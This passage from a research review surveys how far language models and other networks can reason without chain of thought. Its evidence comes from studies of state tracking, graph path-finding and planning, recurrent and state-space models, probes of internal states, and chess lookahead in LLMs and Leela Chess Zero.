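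The shortcut is possible because the operations name the objects. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) uses the example "Move the contents of box A to box B", which does not name the objects being moved. To identify them, the reader has to know what is in box A at that moment. That depends on the earlier steps, and the same dependence makes the cups hard.

### Accuracy by number of updates

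Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave models two tasks with up to ten updates. In one, three people swap what they are holding. In the other, switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off, and each room's final state depends only on the last switch that affects it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3 70B when the prompt did not ask for reasoning.

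| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping objects | 100 | 100 | 58 | 38 | 32 | 24 | 33 |
| Switching lights | 100 | 96 | 90 | 92 | 88 | 68 | 50 |

Each figure comes from only 50 questions, but the contrast is large. The model was close to guessing after three swaps, but with lights it was still well above chance after five updates. When the prompt asked for reasoning, it got 86% right after three swaps. GPT-4o scored at least 90% throughout, even when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. However, its replies still grew longer with the number of updates, almost as much as when the prompt did ask, so it was probably writing out the steps anyway.

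*WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) limited replies to 16 tokens and accepted only a single number. Its prompts give three people some points each, list gains, losses and transfers, and ask for one person's final total. For example, Leo has 15 points, receives 2 from Carol, then loses 2 and then 3, which leaves him with 12. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 18 models tested.

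| Model | 1 update | 3 to 7 updates | 10 to 100 updates | 3 to 7, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 93 | 15 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 82 | 14 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 6 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 52 | 4 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 18 | 6 | 95 |

Across all 18 models, accuracy was 44% with three updates and under 1% with 100. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than two questions in 20 right.

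The theoretical limit on five cups can't explain these failures, because the order of the updates doesn't affect the total. A model could pick out the changes that affect Leo and add them in parallel, which would take six rounds of adding in pairs for 45 numbers. The models evidently hadn't learned to do this reliably, and part of the problem may be finding the right changes among the others. Accuracy fell from 52% when one update affected the person being asked about to 18% when four or more did.

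The wording of the instructions also affected scores a great deal. On questions with three to seven updates, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 23%, because most of its replies started with an explanation and ran out of tokens. With a reworded prompt and the same token limit, it scored 87%, so the lower score is a poor measure of how many updates it can track.

A task's description can also be difficult in itself. The Qwen3 models failed the rotation task from He and colleagues without a chain of thought, but even with full reasoning, the largest of them got only 62% right on four rotations.

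GPT-6 Astra's results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* vary just as widely. It scored 98% on a software benchmark for predicting test cases and 99% on Sally-Anne, which shares its name with a psychological test. In that test, a child must say where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. The model must track both where the object is and where the character believes it is. On a benchmark called hash, Astra scored only 20%, with a horizon of 1.5 minutes of human working time.

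The testers name both Sally-Anne and hash as tasks that require serial reasoning, so that label doesn't predict whether Astra can do a task without chain of thought. A thousand filler tokens raised its hash score by 4.5 points but left about three quarters of the questions unsolved, so more room for parallel work is not enough for most of them. This is consistent with Astra having too few serial steps, but it may also have had little practice at hash. The results don't show how many updates Astra can track, because the testers don't break down the scores by number of updates.

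### Recurrent and state-space models

A recurrent network handles the cup game much as a person does. It reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, starting each update from the result of the last one. Its serial depth therefore grows with the length of the input. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy on longer sequences where the transformers failed. They also learned five-object permutations when the training data included only a few of the intermediate states, which the transformers often could not do. However, LSTMs are slower to train because they can't process the tokens of a text in parallel.

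State-space models such as Mamba are meant to combine a running memory with parallel training, but in Mamba's usual design each update only rescales or rotates parts of the memory separately. These updates lose the order of events, just as doubling a number and then tripling it gives the same result as tripling it and then doubling it. Fujii and Yamakita (2026), in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, cite a proof that such models fall under the same TC0 bound as transformers.

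They changed the update so that it can also mix different parts of the memory, using a reflection. This helps with the cup game because swapping two cups can be represented as a reflection. If the memory holds five numbers, with a 1 for the cup that hides the ball and 0 for the others, a swap exchanges two of the numbers, which is geometrically a reflection. The result of two reflections generally depends on their order.

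The models were trained on sequences of up to 64 swaps, each exchanging two neighbouring objects out of five. The table gives the percentage of final arrangements each model got right.

| Model | 64 swaps | 128 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, one block | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3, two blocks | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Mamba-3, four blocks | 52.9 | 2.3 |
| Mamba-3 with reflections, one block | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet, one layer | 100.0 | 100.0 |

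Gated DeltaNet, an earlier design, also mixes parts of its memory. A single layer with the right kind of update did what four ordinary Mamba-3 blocks could not. However, the model with reflections became less accurate on sequences much longer than 128 swaps.

These newer designs get past the limit on fixed depth, but by less than an LSTM does. Their updates are linear, so n of them can be merged in about log₂ n rounds, like the swaps in the table of cups. This merging also makes parallel training possible. An LSTM applies a nonlinear function at every step, and nobody knows a general way to merge such steps.

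Each filler token, such as a dot, gives a recurrent network another serial step without any written reasoning, because the network updates its memory at every token. In a transformer, filler tokens add only parallel work.

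## Following and planning paths in graphs

Researchers use graphs, which consist of points (nodes) and links between them, to study both following and planning. In a following task, each node has one outgoing link, so the model has no choices to make and must say where a chain of links leads. In a planning task, several links leave the starting node, and the model has to name the one that leads to a given goal. The right choice may only become clear several links later. In both tasks, the prompt lists every link.

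### Following a chain through the prompt

Suppose a prompt lists the links 2→5, 9→7, 4→9 and 7→2 and asks which number comes three links after 4. The chain runs 4→9→7→2, so the answer is 2.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt ran a test of this kind by putting lookup tables in the prompt. When he repeated the question and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two- and three-hop question and more than 75% of four-hop questions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a lookup test with up to ten hops, using no reasoning tokens, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*.

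Astra's success on ten hops doesn't mean that it can do ten steps in a row. By the formula of Sanford and colleagues, five layers are enough for ten hops with pointer doubling, and outsiders can't inspect Astra's layers to find out whether it used such a method. Each hop is also about as easy as possible, because the model only has to find an exact copy of a string. And since Astra made no mistakes, the test doesn't show how long a chain must be before Astra fails.

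A model can name the end of a chain without following it. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025), researchers told Llama 2 7B that A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then asked whose grandfather A is. The model put all its probability on C. When they added a second family, in which D is the father of E and E is the father of F, the model split its probability evenly between C and F. It had identified the people at the ends of chains without working out which of them was at the end of A's. A lookup test therefore needs competing chains, or questions whose answers lie partway along a chain.

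### Choosing the first step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed what they consider a minimal planning task, the path-star graph. Several arms of equal length leave one node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. For example, three arms leave node 5:

- 5→2→9→4
- 5→7→1→8
- 5→3→6→0

The prompt lists the nine links in random order and gives 5 as the start and 8 as the goal. The model has to write the path 5, 7, 1, 8.

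Nothing near node 5 shows which link is right, so the model has to trace an arm to its end before it writes the first step. It could trace all three arms forward until one reaches 8, but starting from the goal is easier because only node 1 leads to 8 and only node 7 leads to 1. Working backward never involves a choice, so it turns the planning task into a following task.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the state-space model Mamba and transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, on 200,000 such graphs. Within each experiment, the graphs had the same shape but different numbers on their nodes. The models learned their training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they picked the right arm about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five.

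The researchers attribute this failure to teacher forcing, the training method in which a model predicts each token of the answer given the correct tokens before it. To predict the 1 in the example, the model can look up the link 7→1 from the 7 it has been given, and it can use the 1 in the same way to predict the 8. Only the 7 requires planning. The model quickly learns to look up one link at a time, and from then on, predicting the later nodes gives it no training in working back from the goal.

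Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. To check for it, they gave trained models a first step onto a randomly chosen arm of the graph. Except on graphs with many arms, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

The model can then learn to plan only from the first step of the answer, which is hard to learn from. Suppose the model can choose any of ten operations at each of four computational steps. Only one of the 10,000 combinations gives the right node, and getting three operations right earns no more credit than getting none right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under some assumptions, that the time needed to find the right combination grows exponentially with the number of computational steps.

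### Changing what the model has to predict

When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path in reverse, from the goal to the start, even models trained from scratch learned the task. This confirms that they could do each lookup. But it is weak evidence about planning in one forward pass, because writing the path in reverse takes only one lookup per node.

Another change did test planning without written steps. During training, the researchers replaced the tokens of the correct answer with placeholders, so the model had to predict every node from the prompt alone. In most cases, the models could not learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and solved new graphs too. In one such model, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal, as it would if the model had learned to work backward.

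*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once, while leaving the correct tokens visible. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, predicting two tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. When tested, the models still produced one token per pass, so they had no extra computation. The models trained to predict one token at a time had enough layers for the task but had not learned to use them for it.

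When a simplified two-layer model chose the first step on a smaller graph, its first layer attended to the goal and its second found the node before the goal. Predicting several tokens also raised accuracy on a puzzle about making logical formulas true, from 10% to 87% with seven tokens. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

Models can also learn this task through ordinary next-token training. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) confirmed that a standard model fails even on a nine-node graph. The same kind of model learned the task when Frydenlund masked or replaced some of the answer tokens during training. It also learned when he listed each arm's links in order, though still mixed with links from the other arms.

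Frydenlund argues that the shortcut is one obstacle and the lack of easier versions of the problem to learn from is another. If the 7 in the example is hidden, the model has to work back from 8 to find the 1, which is a shorter version of the search for the first step. His changes worked less well when the graph had more or longer arms, but their success still refutes the broad claim that next-token training cannot teach this kind of planning.

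### How a small transformer searches a graph

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to name the next node on a path to a goal, using graphs of many shapes, not only star graphs. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps ahead a search must look before it reaches the goal or rules out every other branch.

The choice of training graphs made a large difference. In randomly generated graphs, the lookahead is usually only one or two steps, and models trained on these did poorly on deeper searches. The researchers therefore built a training set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't help. After 883 million examples from this set, a six-layer model was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph they tested. When trained only on lookaheads up to 12, the model could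 also solve searches with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not longer ones.

To find out how the model did this, they changed its attention weights one at a time and checked whether the score of its chosen answer fell or a later attention step changed. They also replaced individual node labels to see which labels each important attention step relied on. From these results they reconstructed the computation for 2,000 graphs.

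In almost all of them, the model kept, for each node, a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merged overlapping sets. If one layer has recorded that node 1 leads to node 3 and that node 3 leads to node 5, the next can record that node 1 leads to node 5. The sets can double in reach with every layer, as in pointer doubling, but here they also cover branches. The model didn't always merge the largest sets available, since it had more layers than it needed. The researchers think this is why training on short searches didn't carry over to much longer ones.

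This algorithm became harder to learn as the maximum graph size increased, and the share of eight-layer training runs that succeeded fell towards zero. Larger models didn't solve this problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, the researchers found no clear relation between a model's size and the amount of training it needed. All the models were small and trained only on graphs, and the paper leaves open whether much larger ones would do better.

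Writing out the search reduced the number of layers the model needed, but large graphs remained difficult. In a depth-first search, the model moves to an unvisited neighbour and turns back when there is none. Three layers were enough for this at every graph size the researchers tried, but training took longer on larger graphs. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that two layers are enough for this kind of written search. A model with one layer would need a width that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

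### How many steps current models can plan

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star graphs to measure how far language models can plan in one forward pass. They asked only for the first node, so the model could not use the shortcut for learning later nodes. They also trained each model on one depth at a time to see whether it could discover the method without practising on easier cases.

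A graph's depth is the number of links from the start to the goal, so a depth of seven takes six lookups back from the goal to the first node. The table shows the greatest depth at which each model clearly beat guessing on graphs with two, three, four, five or ten arms.

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
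| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The fine-tuned models mostly either solved a type of graph almost perfectly or guessed. At depth five, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on graphs with four or five arms but at chance on those with two, three or ten. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, which the researchers couldn't fine-tune, fell more gradually as depth increased. On graphs with five arms, its accuracy, corrected for guessing, was 99% at depth four, 89% at depth five and 61% at depth six.

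A shortage of layers doesn't explain these limits. The small transformer still failed at depth four with 16 or 32 layers instead of eight. Stronger evidence is that fine-tuned models could carry out longer searches than they could learn from direct training. Models fine-tuned only on depth five could solve some graphs up to depth eight, but they learned nothing when trained directly on depths six, seven or eight.

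The models' mistakes on deeper graphs suggest that they search backward from the goal but stop too soon. They often named a node on the correct arm that was too close to the goal, and such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. Models trained to write out the backward path solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates.

Some of the limits in the table may be too low. GPT-4o trained on 100 examples for each type of graph, and the two GPT models answered only 100 test questions per type. The statistical test was also very strict: with two arms, where guessing gives 50 correct answers, a model needed roughly 70 to count as better than chance. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis doubt that more training data would help much, because it didn't raise the limit for the open models. They ran these tests before GPT-6 Astra came out.

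They see the results as support for monitoring the chain of thought, since a model that can't discover long plans internally has to write them down. But their models had to learn each depth without seeing easier cases, whereas real training data mixes easy and hard problems. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer model learned lookaheads of up to 20 from such a mixture. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* reports a similar result for remembered facts, where models needed far less data when they learned shorter chains first. The limit on discovery may therefore be a poor guide to what a model can learn from varied data.

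### Reading later steps from a model's internal state

Another way to study planning is to let a model write out its reasoning and check how early what comes next can be predicted from its internal state. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a probe called Tele-Lens. The paper first appeared in February 2026 as *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*.

At each token of the written reasoning, the probe passes the residual stream at one layer through a small trained network, then uses the model's own output step to turn the result into token scores. The researchers trained separate probes to predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on the same 12 tasks.

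One task was to say whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. When the smaller model had counted all but the last digit, the probe predicted the answer with 51% accuracy, about the same as chance. Once the model had counted the last digit, the probe's accuracy was 97%. The results for Qwen3-32B were almost the same.

In another task, the models had to say whether two nodes were in the same ring of a graph whose links formed either one large ring or two smaller ones. The answer became readable only once the written path had reached the second node or returned to its start. Without a chain of thought, both models scored close to chance on this task and on the counting task.

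The probe could predict wording a little further ahead. For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. Accuracy then fell with distance, except on tasks such as counting digits, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern.

On questions about general knowledge and common sense, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. The researchers used this to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip the rest of its reasoning. With a strict threshold, the model skipped reasoning on 16% of the common-sense questions and none of the digit-counting ones, and average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

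Information that a probe can read may not be part of a plan. The probe predicted the length of the reasoning well on the counting task, where length depends mainly on the number of digits in the prompt, but poorly on the ring task, where length depends on the path between the two nodes.

When the probe fails to predict the answer, that also doesn't show that the model couldn't have worked it out. On almost all of the tasks, Qwen3-32B did better when it had to answer immediately than the probe did when predicting the answer from the start of the model's written reasoning. A model that is about to write out its steps has little need to compute the answer early. Tele-Lens therefore measures how far ahead these models plan while they are writing, which may understate how much they could work out in one pass.

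To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change something inside the model, as Saparov and colleagues did with their small transformer. Their method needs so many forward passes that it is hard to apply to a model the size of Qwen3-32B.

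## Chess mates and logic puzzles answered at once

In chess, a model has to work out the possible moves from the rules, and an opponent chooses every second move, whereas the graph tasks list every link in the prompt and have no opponent. Chess also has a ready-made scale of depth, because the free site Lichess publishes millions of puzzles and labels forced checkmates by their length.

### How deep is a mate in N?

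In a mate in N, the player to move can force checkmate in N moves whatever the opponent replies. The player makes N moves and the opponent makes N − 1, for a total of 2N − 1 plies. With about 30 legal moves on each turn, there are about 30^(2N − 1) possible lines.

| Mate in | Plies | Lines with 30 moves per turn | Lines with 5 checks and 2 replies per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 27,000 | 50 |
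| 3 | 5 | 24.3 million | 500 |
| 4 | 7 | 22 billion | 5,000 |

The last column shows why the scale is imperfect. Many mates consist entirely of checks, and a player in check has few legal replies. If White considers only five checks per turn and Black has two replies to each, a mate in two has 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 lines. But checks mainly reduce the parallel work, because each line is still three plies long and its value still depends on the last ply.

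Familiar patterns can also reduce the number of plies a player has to calculate. In a back-rank mate, a rook or queen mates a king that is shut in behind its own pawns. A player who knows the pattern can see it coming and stop calculating early. Two mate-in-three puzzles can therefore require very different amounts of lookahead.

*Can Large Language Models Play Games?* (2024) defines a puzzle's depth as the number of moves to mate, and leaves out mates in one and two as too simple. How a tester scores a puzzle also matters, because only the first move tests the full depth. If the model plays out a mate in three, the position is a mate in two after its first move and the reply, and a mate in one after its second move and the reply.

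### Direct answers from language models

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, gave several models 100 mates in one, 100 mates in two and 100 mates in three, and asked for the best move at every turn. Of the 600 resulting positions, 300 are mates in one and only 100 are mates in three. The table shows what percentage of replies were legal moves and what percentage were correct.

| Model | Parameters | Legal | Correct |
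|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA | 3 billion | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| RedPajama | 3 billion | 19.3 | 1.2 |
| ChessGPT-Base | 3 billion | 83.7 | 27.9 |
| KinGPT-Chimera | 25 million | 99.5 | 84.6 |

OpenLLaMA and RedPajama are general language models. ChessGPT is RedPajama after further training on chess games, puzzles and websites. Tang built KinGPT as a baseline and trained it only on positions paired with their best moves. This version was trained on 13.4 million positions.

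About 6% of RedPajama's legal moves were correct, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. Random legal moves solved 5.5% of another set of Lichess puzzles in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026). RedPajama can hardly play chess at all, so its score doesn't show how far it can look ahead.

In a separate test of first moves, KinGPT found 85% of mates in one and 83% of mates in two, each with a margin of error of about 9 points. Tang argues that pattern matching largely explains the scores of chess-trained language models, since such a small model can beat them without any other knowledge. KinGPT's scores fit this view, because two extra plies made almost no difference. However, Tang did not examine KinGPT's internal computations, and a network can also learn some lookahead from examples of good moves.

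Some general models do much better. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, report that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if the model got every move right. They gave the model the list of all moves in the game leading up to the puzzle, because an earlier tester had found that this reduced errors. The same tester found that GPT-4 struggled to finish a game without making an illegal move.

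The list of moves is in Portable Game Notation (PGN). The main alternative is Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes as a spatial snapshot of one position. FEN describes the board row by row and uses digits for empty squares, so "3r4" means three empty squares, a black rook and four more empty squares. A model that reads FEN has to count squares to locate the rook, while one that reads PGN has to track the position through every move.

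The prompt can matter as much as the notation. Willison (2024) describes experiments in which the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Giving the model three examples of moves and answers helped a great deal, as did having it repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one. Only the examples are compatible with a direct-answer test, because repeating the moves makes the model write text before it answers.

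Written reasoning helps too, though most chess tests measure the gain only roughly. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) asks 3,500 questions that range from the rules of chess to tactics and the meaning of expert comments. GPT-5 scored 44.0% with thinking off and 79.3% with it on. Thinking added about 17 points for DeepSeek V3.1 and 10 for Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 still wrote more than 1,200 tokens per question with thinking off, so the scores without thinking are not no-CoT scores.

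### GPT-6 Astra on six kinds of puzzle

The September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra did measure immediate answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* includes six puzzle benchmarks.

| Puzzle | Questions | Score | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | 900 | 78% | 1.2 min | 50 s to 2.1 min |
| Tower of London | 340 | 70% | 17 s | 14 to 23 s |
| Puzzle Baron | 700 | 35% | 1.6 min | 1.1 to 2.1 min |
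| Sudoku | 534 | 31% | 1.5 min | 1.3 to 1.7 min |
| Crosswords | 790 | 24% | 28 s | 23 to 34 s |
| KenKen | 219 | 15% | 15 s | 7 to 25 s |

In the Tower of London puzzle, the solver moves balls between pegs, one at a time, until they match a target arrangement. Astra scored more than twice as high on it as on sudoku, but its horizon was shorter because people solve the puzzle much faster than sudoku.

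Sudoku and KenKen can require long chains of deduction. In sudoku, every row, column and box must contain each digit once, and a solver often can't fill one cell until another is filled. KenKen adds arithmetic, since the digits in each outlined group must also combine to a given number, for example by multiplying to 12. People usually pencil possible digits into the cells as a written record of intermediate results, which Astra did not have.

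Depth is only one possible reason for the gap between 78% on chess and 15% on KenKen. Astra has probably trained on far more chess than KenKen, and chess puzzles contain many recurring patterns. Filler tokens could have helped show whether the number puzzles need more parallel work, but the testers don't report filler results for any of the six. They also don't divide the chess puzzles by number of plies, so we can't infer from the 78% score which mate-in-N puzzles Astra can solve.

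### Strong chess without search

Networks trained only on chess show what a forward pass can compute when the model can read the board easily and has had plenty of practice. Ruoss and colleagues collected 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through many future moves, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They then trained transformers on the resulting 15.3 billion examples to predict Stockfish's estimates without search.

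The largest model, with 16 layers and 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

The model evaluates one move at a time, so choosing a move takes about 30 forward passes, one for each legal move. No pass uses the result of another, so they add almost no serial depth. Still, the surrounding software has already played the first ply for the model.

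Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that names its move in one pass. With a 9-million-parameter model, it scored 65.7% on a smaller set of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the version that evaluates each move. They attribute most of the difference to training data, because the one-pass version learns from only the best move in each position, while the other learns from every legal move.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, also contains a policy network that outputs a move in one pass. This network alone solved 88.6% of the 10,000 puzzles, while a search guided by Leela's networks solved 99.6%.

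More layers helped only up to a point. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in their small model and adjusted its width to keep the parameter count constant.

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 54.7% | 40.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 79.5% |

The drop at four layers suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. The jump between four and eight layers is much larger than any later change, so having too few layers probably wasn't the main limit on the deeper models. But those models were also narrower, which may have offset some of the benefit of extra depth.

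The strong chess models sometimes switched between winning plans in positions with a forced mate and failed to finish the game. The training data labeled every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so training did not favor a mate in three over a mate in five. On a mate-in-N test, the resulting failures could be mistaken for a lack of lookahead.

### Future moves inside Leela

A policy network could play chess well by relying entirely on patterns in the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that Leela's policy network also represents future moves. The network has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could examine what it computes at each square.

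In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should process information about the rook move before it outputs the knight move, and h4 is a likely place to find that information.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then used activation patching to copy Leela's state at one square and layer from the changed position into its run on the original position, and measured how much the probability of the right move fell.

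In layer 10, the square where the third ply ends (h4 in the example) mattered far more than most. Replacing its state reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was 0.55 (50% to 37%) for the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first ply ends.

The researchers also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the end square of the third ply to that of the first. They deleted only that connection, out of the head's 4,096. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could identify the third ply's end square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights.

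Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not, because lookahead was most likely in those. The results therefore show that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary games. The study also followed only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives.

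Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer lines and to alternatives. Probes could still find some information about the fifth and seventh plies, though accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh, which is the last ply of a mate in four. The same head in layer 12 also seems to carry information directly from the fifth ply to the first, so the network does not need a separate layer for each step back from one ply to the previous one.

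Cruz also used 609 puzzles in which Leela was undecided between two good first moves. Disturbing the square of the third ply in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as we would expect if it compares the two continuations. Cruz cautions that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could learn that certain arrangements of pieces make h4 important without working through the moves that lead there.

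### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Even a network that looks ahead can favour the right move in a middle layer and then output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the internal state after each of Leela's layers into a choice of move, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which this happened. Almost half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

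They repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and got similar, somewhat weaker results. The third ply's square was again unusually important, and a probe could identify the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved. The network therefore seemed to look ahead normally even though it chose the wrong move.

Most of the right moves were sacrifices, and Leela usually played a quieter move instead. Its last layers give more weight to safety, which makes sense in ordinary games. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the state at layer 13 to make Leela less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of puzzles, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

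### Does failure at easy chess show a lack of lookahead?

Language models often lose or draw chess games that a beginner would win. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), models played against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and non-reasoning models won 0.7%.

Some researchers conclude that the models cannot look ahead internally. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that most models scored below 15% on puzzles and presents this as a sign of persistent limits in long-term reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that models did worst on short tactics, averaging 17.4%, and also did poorly at judging which side stands better. They see this as a deficiency in implicit search and long-term planning. The large gains from written reasoning support this view, as do the star-graph experiments, in which models failed to learn plans more than a few steps long.

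But models can fail at chess before they need to look ahead. In *LLM CHESS*, non-reasoning models made instruction-following errors in 71.9% of their games, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models. These errors are weak evidence about planning. Most of the non-reasoning models' other games were draws, which may well reflect poor planning, since the models survived but couldn't force a mate against an opponent making random moves.

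Misreading the board is another common problem. In tests by Wen and colleagues, GPT-5 sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented pieces, even with written reasoning. Adding a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt improved performance significantly, although the tactics still required looking just as many moves ahead. The chess networks never have this problem because Leela receives each square separately, and Ruoss and colleagues wrote out every empty square so that each square was always in the same place in the input.

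Unfamiliar formats can hide ability too. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that models made no meaningful progress in chess training unless the prompt listed the legal moves. Using FEN or PGN made little difference, but the notation for the moves did matter. The paper suggests that models have seen far more moves written like "Nf3" than like "g1f3", which gives the start and end squares.

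Adding a sentence to the prompt that stated the number of moves to mate had inconsistent effects on the models Tang tested. RedPajama's share of legal moves fell from 19.3% to 3.1%, while OpenLLaMA's rose from 5.5% to 20.0%. ChessGPT's accuracy barely changed, although its developers had reported an increase from 26.5% to 71.4% on their own puzzles.

Finally, a model may fail because it was trained on too little data of the right kind. Tang trained another version of KinGPT on 54,681 positions from games between versions of Stockfish, and it found only 2.2% of the right moves. Tang suggests that a model may not easily learn to solve puzzles from game positions. This version also had about 1/240 as many training positions as the one trained on puzzles, which could explain much of its failure.

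Razlighi and colleagues show more clearly that the training target can limit how far a model looks ahead. They trained models to choose between two corridors that were identical except for a wall in one of them. Models trained only on correct first moves ignored the wall if it was more than two cells away. With the same amount of training, models that learned to draw the whole route took account of walls up to twelve cells away.

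Errors in reading the board and producing a legal move are enough to explain the weakest models' failures, but not all the failures of stronger models. GPT-5 with thinking got 97% on basic questions about the board and the rules, but only 40% on judging positions, where guessing would give 20%. Because it could write at length before answering, its poor result on judging positions doesn't measure one forward pass either.

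### Telling the explanations apart

Before asking for a move, a tester can check whether the model reads the position correctly. The structural questions in *ChessQA* cover which pieces are where, which squares a piece attacks, whether a king is in check and which moves are legal. If a model gets these wrong when it answers at once, its mate-in-N score is a poor measure of its reasoning depth. The tester could also score only the positions that the model reads correctly, just as latent composability is measured only on questions whose facts the model knows.

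Checking for legal moves serves a similar purpose, but correcting illegal moves can make the test too easy. Tang let models try up to ten times per position, with feedback that included a list of legal moves. The share of positions where RedPajama gave a legal move rose to 95.3%, and its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 21.2%. Ten different guesses among 30 legal moves would include the one right move a third of the time, so this improvement doesn't require understanding chess. A fairer method is to list the legal moves at the start and allow one answer.

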